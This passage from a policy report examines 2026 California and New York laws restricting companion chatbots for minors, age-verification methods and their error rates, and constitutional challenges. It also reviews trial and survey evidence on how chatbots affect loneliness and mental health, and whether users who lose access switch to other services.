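California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its duties start on 1 July. The law keeps the broad definition of a companion chatbot from the state's earlier statute. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes companion chatbots as systems marketed for emotional support, but the statutory definition does not mention marketing. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect the law to cover some general chatbots.

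Companies can either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for minors, which include default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. A company that chooses the second option may not change those defaults until it actually knows that the user is an adult, according to the statute's text as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). Adults who wanted to use the chatbot for longer would still have to establish their age.

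People using a chatbot app may not notice an age check. Another California law requires operating systems to collect a user's age when someone sets up an account, and to tell app developers which of four age brackets the user falls into, with divisions at 13, 16 and 18. The law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range. In a web browser, where the company may not receive an age bracket, it must reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. Eichen and Leong report that the proposed rules for doing so allow face scans, government identification and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own statement. If the operating system relies only on the age someone typed in when setting up a phone, the app check will be much weaker than the browser check.

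A company that admits minors must assess the risks to them before releasing a new chatbot, publish a child safety policy, turn off notifications by default and keep a crisis protocol. When it sees a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a linked parent or give the child a direct route to a crisis line. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million, probably including many makers of companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

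A company that excludes minors must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from most of the law's other duties. Excluding minors is therefore the easiest way to comply, although the law doesn't require it.

| | New York, S9051B | California, SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | A flat ban on twelve features | Reasonable measures to prevent fourteen behaviours |
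| Flattery | Any | Only when excessive for the context |
| Personal opinions | Barred | No specific rule |
| Memory | No use of health or personal details from earlier sessions | Off by default, but a parent can turn it on, and the chatbot may use what it needs for safety |
| Daily time limit | None | Two hours, unless a parent changes it |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
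| Maximum civil penalty | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 per child for negligence, $15,000 if intentional |

California's version is better drafted, because it targets only excessive praise and lets a chatbot store the information needed to keep a child safe. New York's is simpler and does not depend on parents setting up linked accounts.

### The vetoed bill and other states

AB 1064, the stricter California bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have kept children from any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of specified harms. Newsom objected that such broad restrictions might lead to a total ban for minors. SB 1119 avoids this by requiring reasonable measures rather than a chatbot that can never misbehave.

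New York's law is closer to AB 1064. It applies if a chatbot produces a barred output, such as flattery, "at any point", and no developer can guarantee that a language model never will. A cautious company might therefore exclude minors, although the law doesn't require it to. The Business Council made a similar prediction about the earlier version.

Twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws by the start of September, before either new law was signed. Three lawyers compare them in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Ten add protections for minors, most of which apply only when the company knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado and Georgia require commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age,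 though in Georgia these need only be proportionate to the risk of sexually explicit content. Connecticut forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of listed harmful interactions, much the same test that Newsom rejected.

Congress has done little by comparison. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks for chatbot accounts. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI. Italy's data protection authority fined the developer of the companion app Replika €5 million in 2025, partly because it lacked an effective age check. That year, Australia's online safety regulator approved industry codes requiring age checks for chatbots that can produce sexually explicit conversation.

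### Character.AI's exclusion of minors

Character.AI went further than any of these state laws require. In autumn 2025 it limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then banned them from it entirely in late November. They could still use the app to make things such as videos and stories with its characters. The ban fits the problem fairly well, because relationships like Sewell Setzer's develop through open-ended conversation with a character.

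The effect on harm is unknown. A fall in the number of minors on the service would not show whether harm fell, since some may have claimed to be adults or moved to other apps. A good study would follow the teenagers who lost access and compare them with similar teenagers who used companions elsewhere.

### How OpenAI estimates age

OpenAI lets minors use ChatGPT but gives them a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens. It launched on 18 August 2026 and is for anyone who gives an age of 13 to 17 or whom the company's software classifies as under 18. According to Constantin (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language, call itself a friend or suggest that it has feelings. Teenagers and parents can set quiet hours.

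OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that the software considers the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use the service, and how long the account has existed. It can override the date of birth the user gave. An adult it mistakes for a minor can send a live selfie or government identification to Persona, an outside company. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate, but not the image.

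Persona deletes the image within seven days, while OpenAI stores the date of birth or estimate. New York's law requires immediate deletion of information collected to determine age, so both practices may have to change there.

#### Minors who pass as adults

The system classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report described by the news site The Decoder. With about 100 million underage users a week, that is about 12 million minors. The figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the system may have improved since.

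A 12 per cent error rate might meet New York's limit for 17-year-olds but would be far too high for 13-year-olds. An average for all minors doesn't show which of them the system misses. Seventeen-year-olds presumably account for many of the errors, because they write and behave much like 18-year-olds.

#### Adults whom the system takes for minors

Age detection also mistakes adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the software placed some adults in teen mode, and that some worried that getting out would compromise their privacy. Even a modest error rate could affect many people. If, for illustration, 500 million adults used the service and the system misjudged 5 per cent of them, teen mode would contain 25 million adults and 88 million minors, so more than one in five of its users would be adults.

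A company can usually make a given system catch more minors only by letting it mistake more adults for minors. New York's rules limit how often minors may be missed, but not how often adults may be wrongly refused. Tech Policy Press' *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice* argues that this encourages companies to choose methods that wrongly refuse adults, and calls for a limit on both errors. The rules do require companies to measure wrongful refusals and offer an appeal. If every method gives an inconclusive result and the company has no other knowledge that the user is a minor, it may presume the user is an adult. But the test reports stay private, so outsiders will have trouble telling how often adults are wrongly refused.

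### Should chatbots exclude minors altogether?

The Ethics and Public Policy Center would bar minors from companion chatbots completely. The best argument for a ban is that it doesn't depend on a company's safeguards working. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reported on more than 4,000 test prompts sent before and after the launch of teen mode. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts, but no parental alerts arrived. ChatGPT did reliably refuse explicit sexual roleplay, but some other protections got worse. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, wants OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it is safe for them.

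That recommendation goes beyond the New York law that Common Sense Media supported. The two positions are compatible if the law improves the safeguards, but the test results suggest that banning specific features does not guarantee a safe product.

One argument against excluding young people from chatbots is that many already use them. *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52 per cent used one at least a few times a month. In a RAND study, 19.2 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Supporters of exclusion take these figures as evidence that many young people are at risk, while opponents argue that many would lose a source of help. The figures do not show whether the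 chatbots helped.

The critics also object to the age checks themselves. ITIF opposes making every user prove their age, which can mean handing over a face scan or a passport to ask questions that people could once ask anonymously. FIRE regards chatbot use as protected speech, and Public Knowledge warns that such rules could backfire on young people. New York addresses the privacy concern by requiring quick deletion of the data and an alternative to government identification. This reduces the loss of privacy but doesn't eliminate it, since the alternative may be a selfie, and users have to trust the company to delete it.

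Banning teenagers entirely is easier to justify for apps whose main purpose is a simulated relationship, because teenagers who lose one still have other ways to get information. For a general chatbot, restricting features seems better, because schoolwork is a common use and a ban would end that use to prevent harms that arise mostly in a different kind of conversation.

### How these laws differ from a minimum gun age

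The New York and California laws let a 15-year-old use a chatbot, but it must not flatter them, or must stop after an hour. These laws are more like a rule limiting young buyers to less dangerous guns than like a minimum purchase age, such as the federal rule that bars licensed dealers from selling a handgun to a 20-year-old.

Both kinds of law require adults to prove their age. A gun buyer shows identification to a dealer at the time of purchase, and the check doesn't reveal what the buyer later does with the gun. A chatbot user may have to prove their age to a company that also holds a record of their private conversations. The company can also reassess the user's age later, as when OpenAI moves an adult's existing ChatGPT account into teen mode. But an adult who refuses the check can still use a limited chatbot, whereas a gun buyer who refuses can't buy the gun.

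The gun evidence doesn't show how well chatbot age limits will work, because limiting what a chatbot may say doesn't keep a highly lethal method out of reach, as a minimum purchase age for guns does.

### What *Paxton* allows

The main precedent for online age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Texas requires websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that because states may keep such material from minors, they may also require proof of age, even though this incidentally burdens adults. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The dissenters would have applied the stricter test that courts usually use for laws based on the content of speech.

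*Paxton* strongly supports age checks for sexually explicit chatbot conversations, which both states restrict. It gives much less support to the rules on flattery, opinions and friendship, because minors generally have a right to receive such speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence like sexual material.

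The states can reply that they are regulating a product's design, not ideas, and that minors may still discuss any subject they like. This argument is most convincing for the rules against a chatbot pretending to be human, since the law has always given states more power to punish deception, and least convincing for New York's rule against personal opinions.

Lower courts have disagreed about similar laws on social media:

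- **Virginia.** In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s, as Kalau (2026), in *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, reports. The judge thought that NetChoice, the tech trade group that sued, would probably win on First Amendment grounds. California's time limits for chatbots are similar, so this is the ruling that most threatens SB 1119.
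- **Ohio.** In June the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with a state law requiring parental consent for under-16s. Masnick and Gellis (2026), in *Netchoice stories*, see the ruling as evidence that *Paxton* is spreading beyond pornography. But Ohio still couldn't enforce the law in August, according to MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026).
- **Texas.** In July the Supreme Court let the state enforce a law requiring parental consent before minors download apps, as Law360's *Supreme Court Lets Texas Age Verification Law Stand* reported. The order allowed enforcement while the challenge continued and did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

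A lawsuit against another New York law could threaten the state's chatbot law. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice sued in November to block the SAFE for Kids Act, whose age-check rules the chatbot law borrows. If NetChoice wins, a fallback in the chatbot law would keep age checks in place for chatbots. But a ruling that New York may not make adults prove their age to see a personalised feed would give chatbot companies a strong argument that the state may not make adults do so to hear a chatbot's opinion.

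## How chatbots affect people at risk, and what happens when access ends

Age limits, suspensions and court orders can prevent only the harm that access to a chatbot causes. If a lonely or deluded person would have been just as unwell without a chatbot, taking it away does not help and may remove a source of comfort. General chatbots seem to have small average effects on adults' mental health, and the evidence on use over several weeks points slightly towards harm. Researchers know much less about the effects on people who were already ill, who are the main reason for restrictions.

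### Trials of general and companion chatbots

Unhappy people may turn to chatbots because they are unhappy, so a link between use and distress is weak evidence that chatbots cause distress. Four large trials since 2025 have avoided this problem by assigning participants at random, and each made a different comparison.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab gave every participant a ChatGPT account and varied the voice and the topics. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, built versions of one model that differed in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they joked, professed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*,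 asked half of a large French sample to have a personal conversation with an AI every day. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid ChatGPT users to stop using it.

The table gives effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another. A change of 0.1 SD would move someone in the middle of a group past about 4 per cent of its members.

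| Trial | People | Length | Randomised comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT | 981 who finished, of 2,539 | 28 days | Text or two kinds of voice; personal, practical or free topics | Personal topics brought more loneliness but less dependence than free topics |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults | 4 weeks | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding model; emotional or political topics | Relationship-seeking made no difference to emotional health (0.00 SD); emotional topics made it 0.06 SD worse |
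| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 French adults | 28 days | Daily personal conversation or usual behaviour | More loneliness and depressive feeling, lower life satisfaction |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 US ChatGPT users | 14 days | 14 days without AI or one day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI; no clear change in emotional state |

The French trial is the best evidence that chatbots can do harm, because it is the largest and its comparison group carried on with ordinary life. People who talked to an AI also ate dinner alone more often and spent less time with friends and family. In Osmonbekov's *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (2026), Fréget suggests that some conversations reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving a person less inclined to go out. But the harm could still be slight in every category, because the trial was planned to be large enough to detect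 differences of 0.06 standard deviations, according to its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026). The participants who confided in a chatbot also did so because a survey asked them to, and people who choose to do so may react differently.

The trial by Zhao and colleagues most resembles a restriction. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, so the result suggests what a universal restriction might do rather than what happens when one company closes one account. Participants who were blocked had more in-person contact with others, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from a chatbot. Two weeks after the trial, when everyone could use AI again, the participants who had been blocked were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the comparison group.

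However, 84 per cent of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. All had said they would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to it. In the one-day group 26 per cent dropped out, compared with 14 per cent in the two-week group, so the groups may have become less alike.

Kirk and colleagues provide the best evidence on dependence. Participants rated their sadness when conversations ended about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale with relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot than with relationship-avoiding ones. Twenty-three per cent of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. One extra person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The pattern is a warning sign but does not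 amount to a diagnosis of addiction.

Attachment was strongest with moderately relationship-seeking chatbots, and the warmest ones put people off. Kirk and colleagues found that typical models released in 2025 were close to the level that produced the most attachment, so a company could probably reduce dependence by making its chatbot less personal with all users.

The OpenAI and MIT trial is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Its heaviest users ended up more dependent and less sociable, but participants chose how long to spend with ChatGPT, so lonely people may have talked to it more. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show how four weeks without one would have affected them.

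Smaller studies help explain why users' impressions of chatbots are more favorable than these results. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that a single 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person. People felt this relief repeatedly when they had such conversations every day for a week.

Chatting with a bot does not seem to reduce loneliness in a lasting way. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI or writing one-sentence journal entries. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which daily companion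 chats had no overall effect on loneliness. The comparison group played word games, which were more habit-forming than the companion.

### People who began in poor mental health

An average across a general sample can hide serious harm to a few people. If chatbots made one user in 1,000 worse by 2 SD, a very large deterioration, the average would move by only 0.002 SD. Even the French trial could not detect a change that small, yet among a billion users, a million people would be much worse off.

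The trials report little about people who started out unwell. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, participants' starting scores strongly predicted their final scores, and lonelier participants showed more emotional signals in their chats. Participants whose emotional dependence was high when first measured, a week into the trial, improved more with an engaging voice than with text. This hints that a warm chatbot does not necessarily make dependence worse, but it is one result among many comparisons.

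*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a six-week trial of the well-being app Flourish at three American sites, found no significant difference in benefit between people who started with better mental health and those who started with worse. Some of the researchers have ties to the app's maker, and comparisons like this easily miss real differences. We can also learn little from a well-being app about the effects of companion chatbots that people use for romance or late-night confession.

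The worrying results come from observational research. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44 per cent of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile moods during and after use. Among mildly distressed users, the benefits mostly lasted less than a day and then reversed. But distressed people have unstable moods anyway, and the study had no randomised group that went without a companion. The findings justify a medically supervised trial with such users, but are a weak basis for estimating how many of them chatbots harm.

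### Delusions and lawsuits

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, but it cites research suggesting that they might amplify delusions in people already prone to them. It also cites platform data showing that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute crisis such as psychosis or mania. The company could help or harm these people, but the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made them ill, because any group of hundreds of millions will include many people with psychosis.

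The evidence for a causal role comes mainly from clinical reports. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, warned in The Lancet Psychiatry that chatbots may reinforce "false beliefs and grandiose delusions", according to Digi Bangla Tech's *Study Warns AI Chatbots May Reinforce Delusions in Vulnerable Users* (2026). He noted that GPT-4 sometimes used spiritual language that could make users feel uniquely important.

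A good case report can show that a delusion grew during heavy chatbot use, what the chatbot wrote, and whether the patient improved after stopping, but not how many similar users stayed well or whether this patient would have become ill without the chatbot. The man in *Doe v. OpenAI*, for instance, already feared for his life before ChatGPT existed.

Lawsuits have the same limits, and lawyers also choose the worst cases and the most damaging exchanges. But a court can make a company hand over complete chat logs. If the logs showed a chatbot repeatedly discouraging a suicidal person from seeking help, they would be strong evidence that it contributed to the person's death. They would not show how many other users chatbots had steered towards help.

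### Heavy use and distress

Surveys that follow users over time can show whether distress or chatbot use came first. PsyPost reports on a 12-month study in four countries in which lonely people turned to chatbots more, and chatbot use then predicted greater loneliness. The study surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months, according to 404 Media. Distress therefore probably causes some of the use, and use may cause some of the distress, though a third factor, such as a divorce, could also drive both.

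*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. Sustained heavy use was associated with lower well-being. The link ran mostly through less time spent with other people in person, but that estimated effect was only about 0.02 standard deviations. Because the second survey measured use, contact and well-being at the same time, the same pattern would appear if depressed people had withdrawn from friends and turned to Character.AI.

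Zhang compares AI companionship to a "social snack" because it eases loneliness briefly without providing what a friendship does (Stanford University, 2026). The danger is a vicious circle in which people with few friends use companions intensively and see even less of other people. The researchers are considering usage limits and referrals to human support, both of which would let users keep access.

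### Evidence that chatbots help

Chatbots designed for therapy have the best evidence of benefit. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools trials of chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. Across ten studies with 1,301 participants, depression fell by 0.40 SD (95 per cent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.62). That would move someone in the middle of the group to about the 34th percentile for symptoms. Results varied considerably between studies. Eight studies with 1,161 participants found no effect on anxiety.

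Most therapy chatbots differ from ChatGPT, but newer ones use the same kind of technology. The review *The Digital Mirror* describes a trial by Heinz and colleagues in which 210 patients were either treated with a generative AI chatbot for a month or put on a waiting list. Symptoms improved more among patients who used the chatbot. Comparison with a waiting list tends to make any treatment look more effective, but it is appropriate for people who would otherwise get no care. Rules for chatbots should therefore avoid covering therapy products by accident.

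Most of the evidence that general and companion chatbots help people comes from users' own reports. Miers and Yeh cite two surveys in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. In the first, of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 (about 3 per cent) said the companion had helped them avoid suicide. In the second, 13 per cent of people aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for mental health advice, and over 92 per cent of those found it helpful.

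Both surveys rely on self-reports. The 30 Replika users know better than anyone how close they came to suicide, but they can't know what they would have done without the app, and a survey can't reach users who died. Even so, anyone who treats the lawsuits as evidence that chatbots contribute to suicides should treat these accounts as evidence that they prevent some, because both depend on explaining one person's crisis after the event. Thirty cases can't show that Replika prevents more suicides than it contributes to, but they make it reckless to assume that it contributes to more than it prevents.

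Users can sincerely find advice helpful even if it does them no lasting good. People in the French trial enjoyed their conversations but still ended up lonelier than the comparison group. The advice may also have worked. A teenager who asked a chatbot how to calm down before an exam may have needed nothing more.

Interviews give a better sense of what people would lose. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who used their AI romantic partners for support between therapy sessions. One said her companion helped her keep taking her medication. Miers and Yeh add that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. For those people, the alternative to a chatbot may be nobody, so trials that compare a chatbot with a human companion may use the wrong comparison.

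### When access or personality changes suddenly

Zhao's participants agreed to stop using AI, were paid to do so and knew when they would get it back. A suspended user has none of these advantages, so the trial is weak evidence of how people respond to suddenly losing access.

Two changes to popular products are more informative. In February 2023 Luka, Replika's maker, removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users wrote that their companion had suddenly become cold or unfamiliar, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. About a month later Luka restored the earlier version for existing users. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Users attached to GPT-4o's warmth protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

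Those reports come from people upset enough to post, so we can't tell from them how common severe distress was or how long it lasted. They do show that attached users can be hurt even when they aren't banned, since both groups kept their accounts and lost only a familiar personality. A product change that applies to everyone therefore carries some of the same risk as restricting individuals.

In a more controlled trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of conversations rose over the month in every group, mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Among those who said goodbye to the most distant version, 15.8 per cent felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. This suggests that the way a chatbot handles a parting can affect how people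 feel afterwards, and a bare notice that an account is closed is a very distant way to part.

Public Citizen, an American consumer-advocacy group, wants to keep humanlike chatbots away from children, but the notes to its *Model State Law* mention cases in which abrupt updates triggered mental health crises in dependent users. The notes recommend a transition period in which companies slowly wind down use by existing child users and accept no new ones. Character.AI excluded minors in roughly this way, but took only weeks.

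Ending access gradually suits age limits, because legislators set the starting date well in advance. When a company suspends a user to stop them harassing a former partner, a delay would expose the victim to the harassment for longer. The company can close the account at once and still tell the user why, how to appeal and where to find help from a person.

Users who endanger only themselves are the hardest case. Miers and Yeh argue that cutting off a conversation can deepen a suicidal person's distress, and note that suicide-prevention training puts building trust before referral. Their article is an opinion piece, and no trial has tested the claim on chatbots, but the comparison with guns supports their caution. A red-flag order takes away a person's guns, while closing an account removes no method of suicide and may take away the only thing the person confides in. Unless the chatbot is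 actively encouraging suicide, changing how it responds seems safer than shutting the user out.

### Deaths and violence

None of these studies measured deaths or violence with and without access to a chatbot. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so a randomised trial in the general population would need to follow about 2.5 million people in each group for a year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in suicides. Attacks like the one in Tumbler Ridge are far rarer, so a trial of those is not feasible.

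Gun researchers faced the same problem and turned to death records. Chatbot companies could let independent researchers match suspended accounts to death and arrest records, then compare those users with users whom reviewers flagged but narrowly decided not to suspend. The two groups should be fairly similar, so this comparison would be better than any available for red-flag orders. The matching would need strict privacy protection and would work only for users whose real identity the company knows.

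State laws give researchers a second chance to study the effect. New York and California will restrict chatbots for minors from 2027, while other states have weaker rules or none, so researchers could compare youth suicide rates across states before and after the restrictions begin. But few of the young people who die will have been heavy chatbot users, so a real effect could be too small to see in statewide totals, as may have happened with red-flag orders.

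## Whether restricted users go elsewhere

Even good data on deaths would be hard to interpret without knowing what people did after losing access to a chatbot. Studies of other online restrictions find that most use continues, either on the restricted service or on a similar one. Nobody seems to have measured how many restricted chatbot users switch to something else, or whether the alternative is safer.

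### Why the substitute matters

Removing a gun can save a person who attempts suicide anyway, because the substitute is far less lethal (a chance of death of about 0.03 per attempt against 0.90 in the four-state study of red-flag orders). The same reasoning applies to any restriction:

benefit = people restricted × (harm with the product − harm with whatever they use instead)

Harm here means the average risk per person minus any good the product does. The gap between the two kinds of harm is large and fairly well measured for guns, but researchers have measured neither kind for chatbots. The closest evidence is the trial in which Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 AI services at once, whereas someone who loses one account can still use the other 35.

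Suppose a company closes the accounts of 1,000 users, each of whom would have a 2 per cent chance of a serious crisis in the next year if they kept using its chatbot. Without the closures, about 20 would have a crisis. If all 1,000 move to a chatbot with better safeguards and their risk falls to 1 per cent, the closures prevent about ten crises. If they all move to a companion app with no crisis protocol and nobody reviewing conversations, and their risk rises to 3 per cent, the closures lead to about ten more crises than if the accounts had stayed open.

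A restriction provides no benefit when the user gets back into the same chatbot, and the company may lose track of them, as OpenAI did with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. A chatbot restriction can't do much unless many people stop altogether or turn to safer substitutes, whereas a gun order can save lives even if nearly everyone switches to another method.

### Age checks on pornography sites

The best data on switching come from American laws that require pornography sites to check visitors' ages. Twenty-five states have passed one since 2023. Pornhub, the largest site, responded in most of these states by blocking all visitors. The next two largest, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws.

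In *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, Brown, Davis and Pope (2026) used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 American internet users to compare devices in states where Pornhub had closed with devices in states where it was still open. The comparison ran from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. The panel records where a device's owner lives, so they could still count visits by people who used a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location.

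Time on Pornhub fell by 54 per cent, or 0.76 minutes per device a week, but total time on adult sites fell by only about 0.5 minutes, or 8 per cent. The table shows what happened to the time previously spent on the 25 most popular sites.

| What happened to the time | Per 100 hours on the top 25 sites | Share of the time on sites that restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| It was already on sites that ignored the laws | 50 | – |
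| It continued on restricted sites, probably through VPNs | 30 | 59% |
| It moved to sites that ignored the laws | 10 | 21% |
| It ended | 10 | 21% |

The 30 hours are an inference, because the panel does not record whether a visitor used a VPN. Visitors may have spent some of that time reading the notice that Pornhub had closed, though Brown and colleagues think this accounts for little of it.

Half of the time was spent on sites that never complied, so users had no restriction to evade there. Pornhub was prominent and had already been through a scandal over illegal videos, while its two main rivals were less well known and belonged to a Czech company that American states would find hard to sue. Noncompliance would probably matter for chatbots too, because a chatbot law would also be easiest to enforce against the best-known companies.

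More encouragingly, Brown and colleagues found no meaningful shift towards obscure sites in data on visits to more than 200,000 other adult sites. But this may be only because two large sites, XVideos and XNXX, were still open.

Google searches show the same switching. *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) compared states that had passed these laws with weighted averages of other states. Searches for a leading site that ignored the laws rose by 48.1 per cent, and searches for VPNs rose by 23.6 per cent. An earlier version of the study, *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, reported a 51 per cent fall in searches for the main site that complied. Searches probably exaggerate the switching, since the browsing records imply that time on the non-compliant sites rose by only about 21 per cent.

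If the 1,000 chatbot users in the earlier example divided the same way as the time on restricted sites, about 590 would keep using the same chatbot, 205 would move to the less supervised app and 205 would stop. If stopping cut a person's risk to 1 per cent, the closures would prevent about two crises among those who stopped and cause about two among those who moved, so the total would still be about 20. If the less supervised app were no riskier than the original chatbot, the closures would prevent about two of the 20 crises.

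The browsing study's main weakness here is that its panel contains only adults. People aged 18 to 24 reduced their viewing less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs, which suggests that teenagers would evade a block easily. But viewing on desktop computers fell more in households with children than in those without, which suggests the opposite. The panel also misses private browsing, and 87 per cent of its devices are desktops, although most people watch pornography on phones.

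### Britain, Italy and China

Britain has required pornography sites to check ages under its Online Safety Act since July 2025. *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that access to these sites fell by 30 to 50 per cent, while subscriptions to some VPNs rose by more than 1,000 per cent.

The fall in access probably overstates the fall in viewing. If the figures count visits from British internet addresses, anybody who began using a VPN would appear to have stopped viewing. The rise in VPN subscriptions is also hard to interpret without knowing how many there were before. Four years before the checks began, City, University of London (2021) reported that 46 per cent of the 16- and 17-year-olds it surveyed had already used a VPN or a similar privacy tool.

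The only national experiment with blocking a chatbot took place in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the block later that month. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. In the first two working days of the block, less experienced Italian programmers became about 10 per cent more likely to produce any output. Experienced programmers did slightly less routine work, such as fixing bugs.

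*Beyond Code* (2025) instead found that the productivity of Italian developers immediately fell by 8.7 per cent. The two studies differ on whether the block helped or hurt, but neither would be likely to find a change if everyone had evaded it. Italian searches for VPNs rose during the block and returned to normal afterwards, so some people probably did evade it. Switching to another chatbot was also harder in April 2023, when ChatGPT had few rivals, than it is now that there are many.

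China has restricted minors' online gaming since 2019, and in 2021 it cut the allowance to one hour a day on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. In a 2023 study, David Zendle and colleagues analysed about seven billion hours of play on Chinese accounts and found no credible evidence that the 2019 limits had reduced heavy gaming. Their data did not include players' ages, so they could have missed a drop among minors, whose play would be a small part of the total.

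### Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children who hold accounts face no penalty. *Early days, early insights* (2026), an evaluation by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban and again about three months after it began.

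| Children aged 10 to 15 | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had their own account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Had used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging services every day | 40.5% | 52.3% |
| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used social media without their parents knowing (share of users) | 23.3% | 33.3% |

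About 13 per cent of the children no longer had an account. Of the whole sample, 10 per cent still used a restricted platform without an account of their own, and only 3 per cent had stopped using these platforms entirely.

Children rarely had to work hard to keep their accounts. Half of those who still had one said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 7.4 per cent had used a VPN, and 10.9 per cent had help from a parent.

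The rise in messaging may be displacement, but there was no comparison group and the surveys covered different seasons, with the first running into the summer holidays. The fall in parents' awareness is more worrying, because a child who hides their use is less likely to ask for help. Chatbot restrictions could also lead children to hide their use, particularly where the safeguards depend on alerts to parents.

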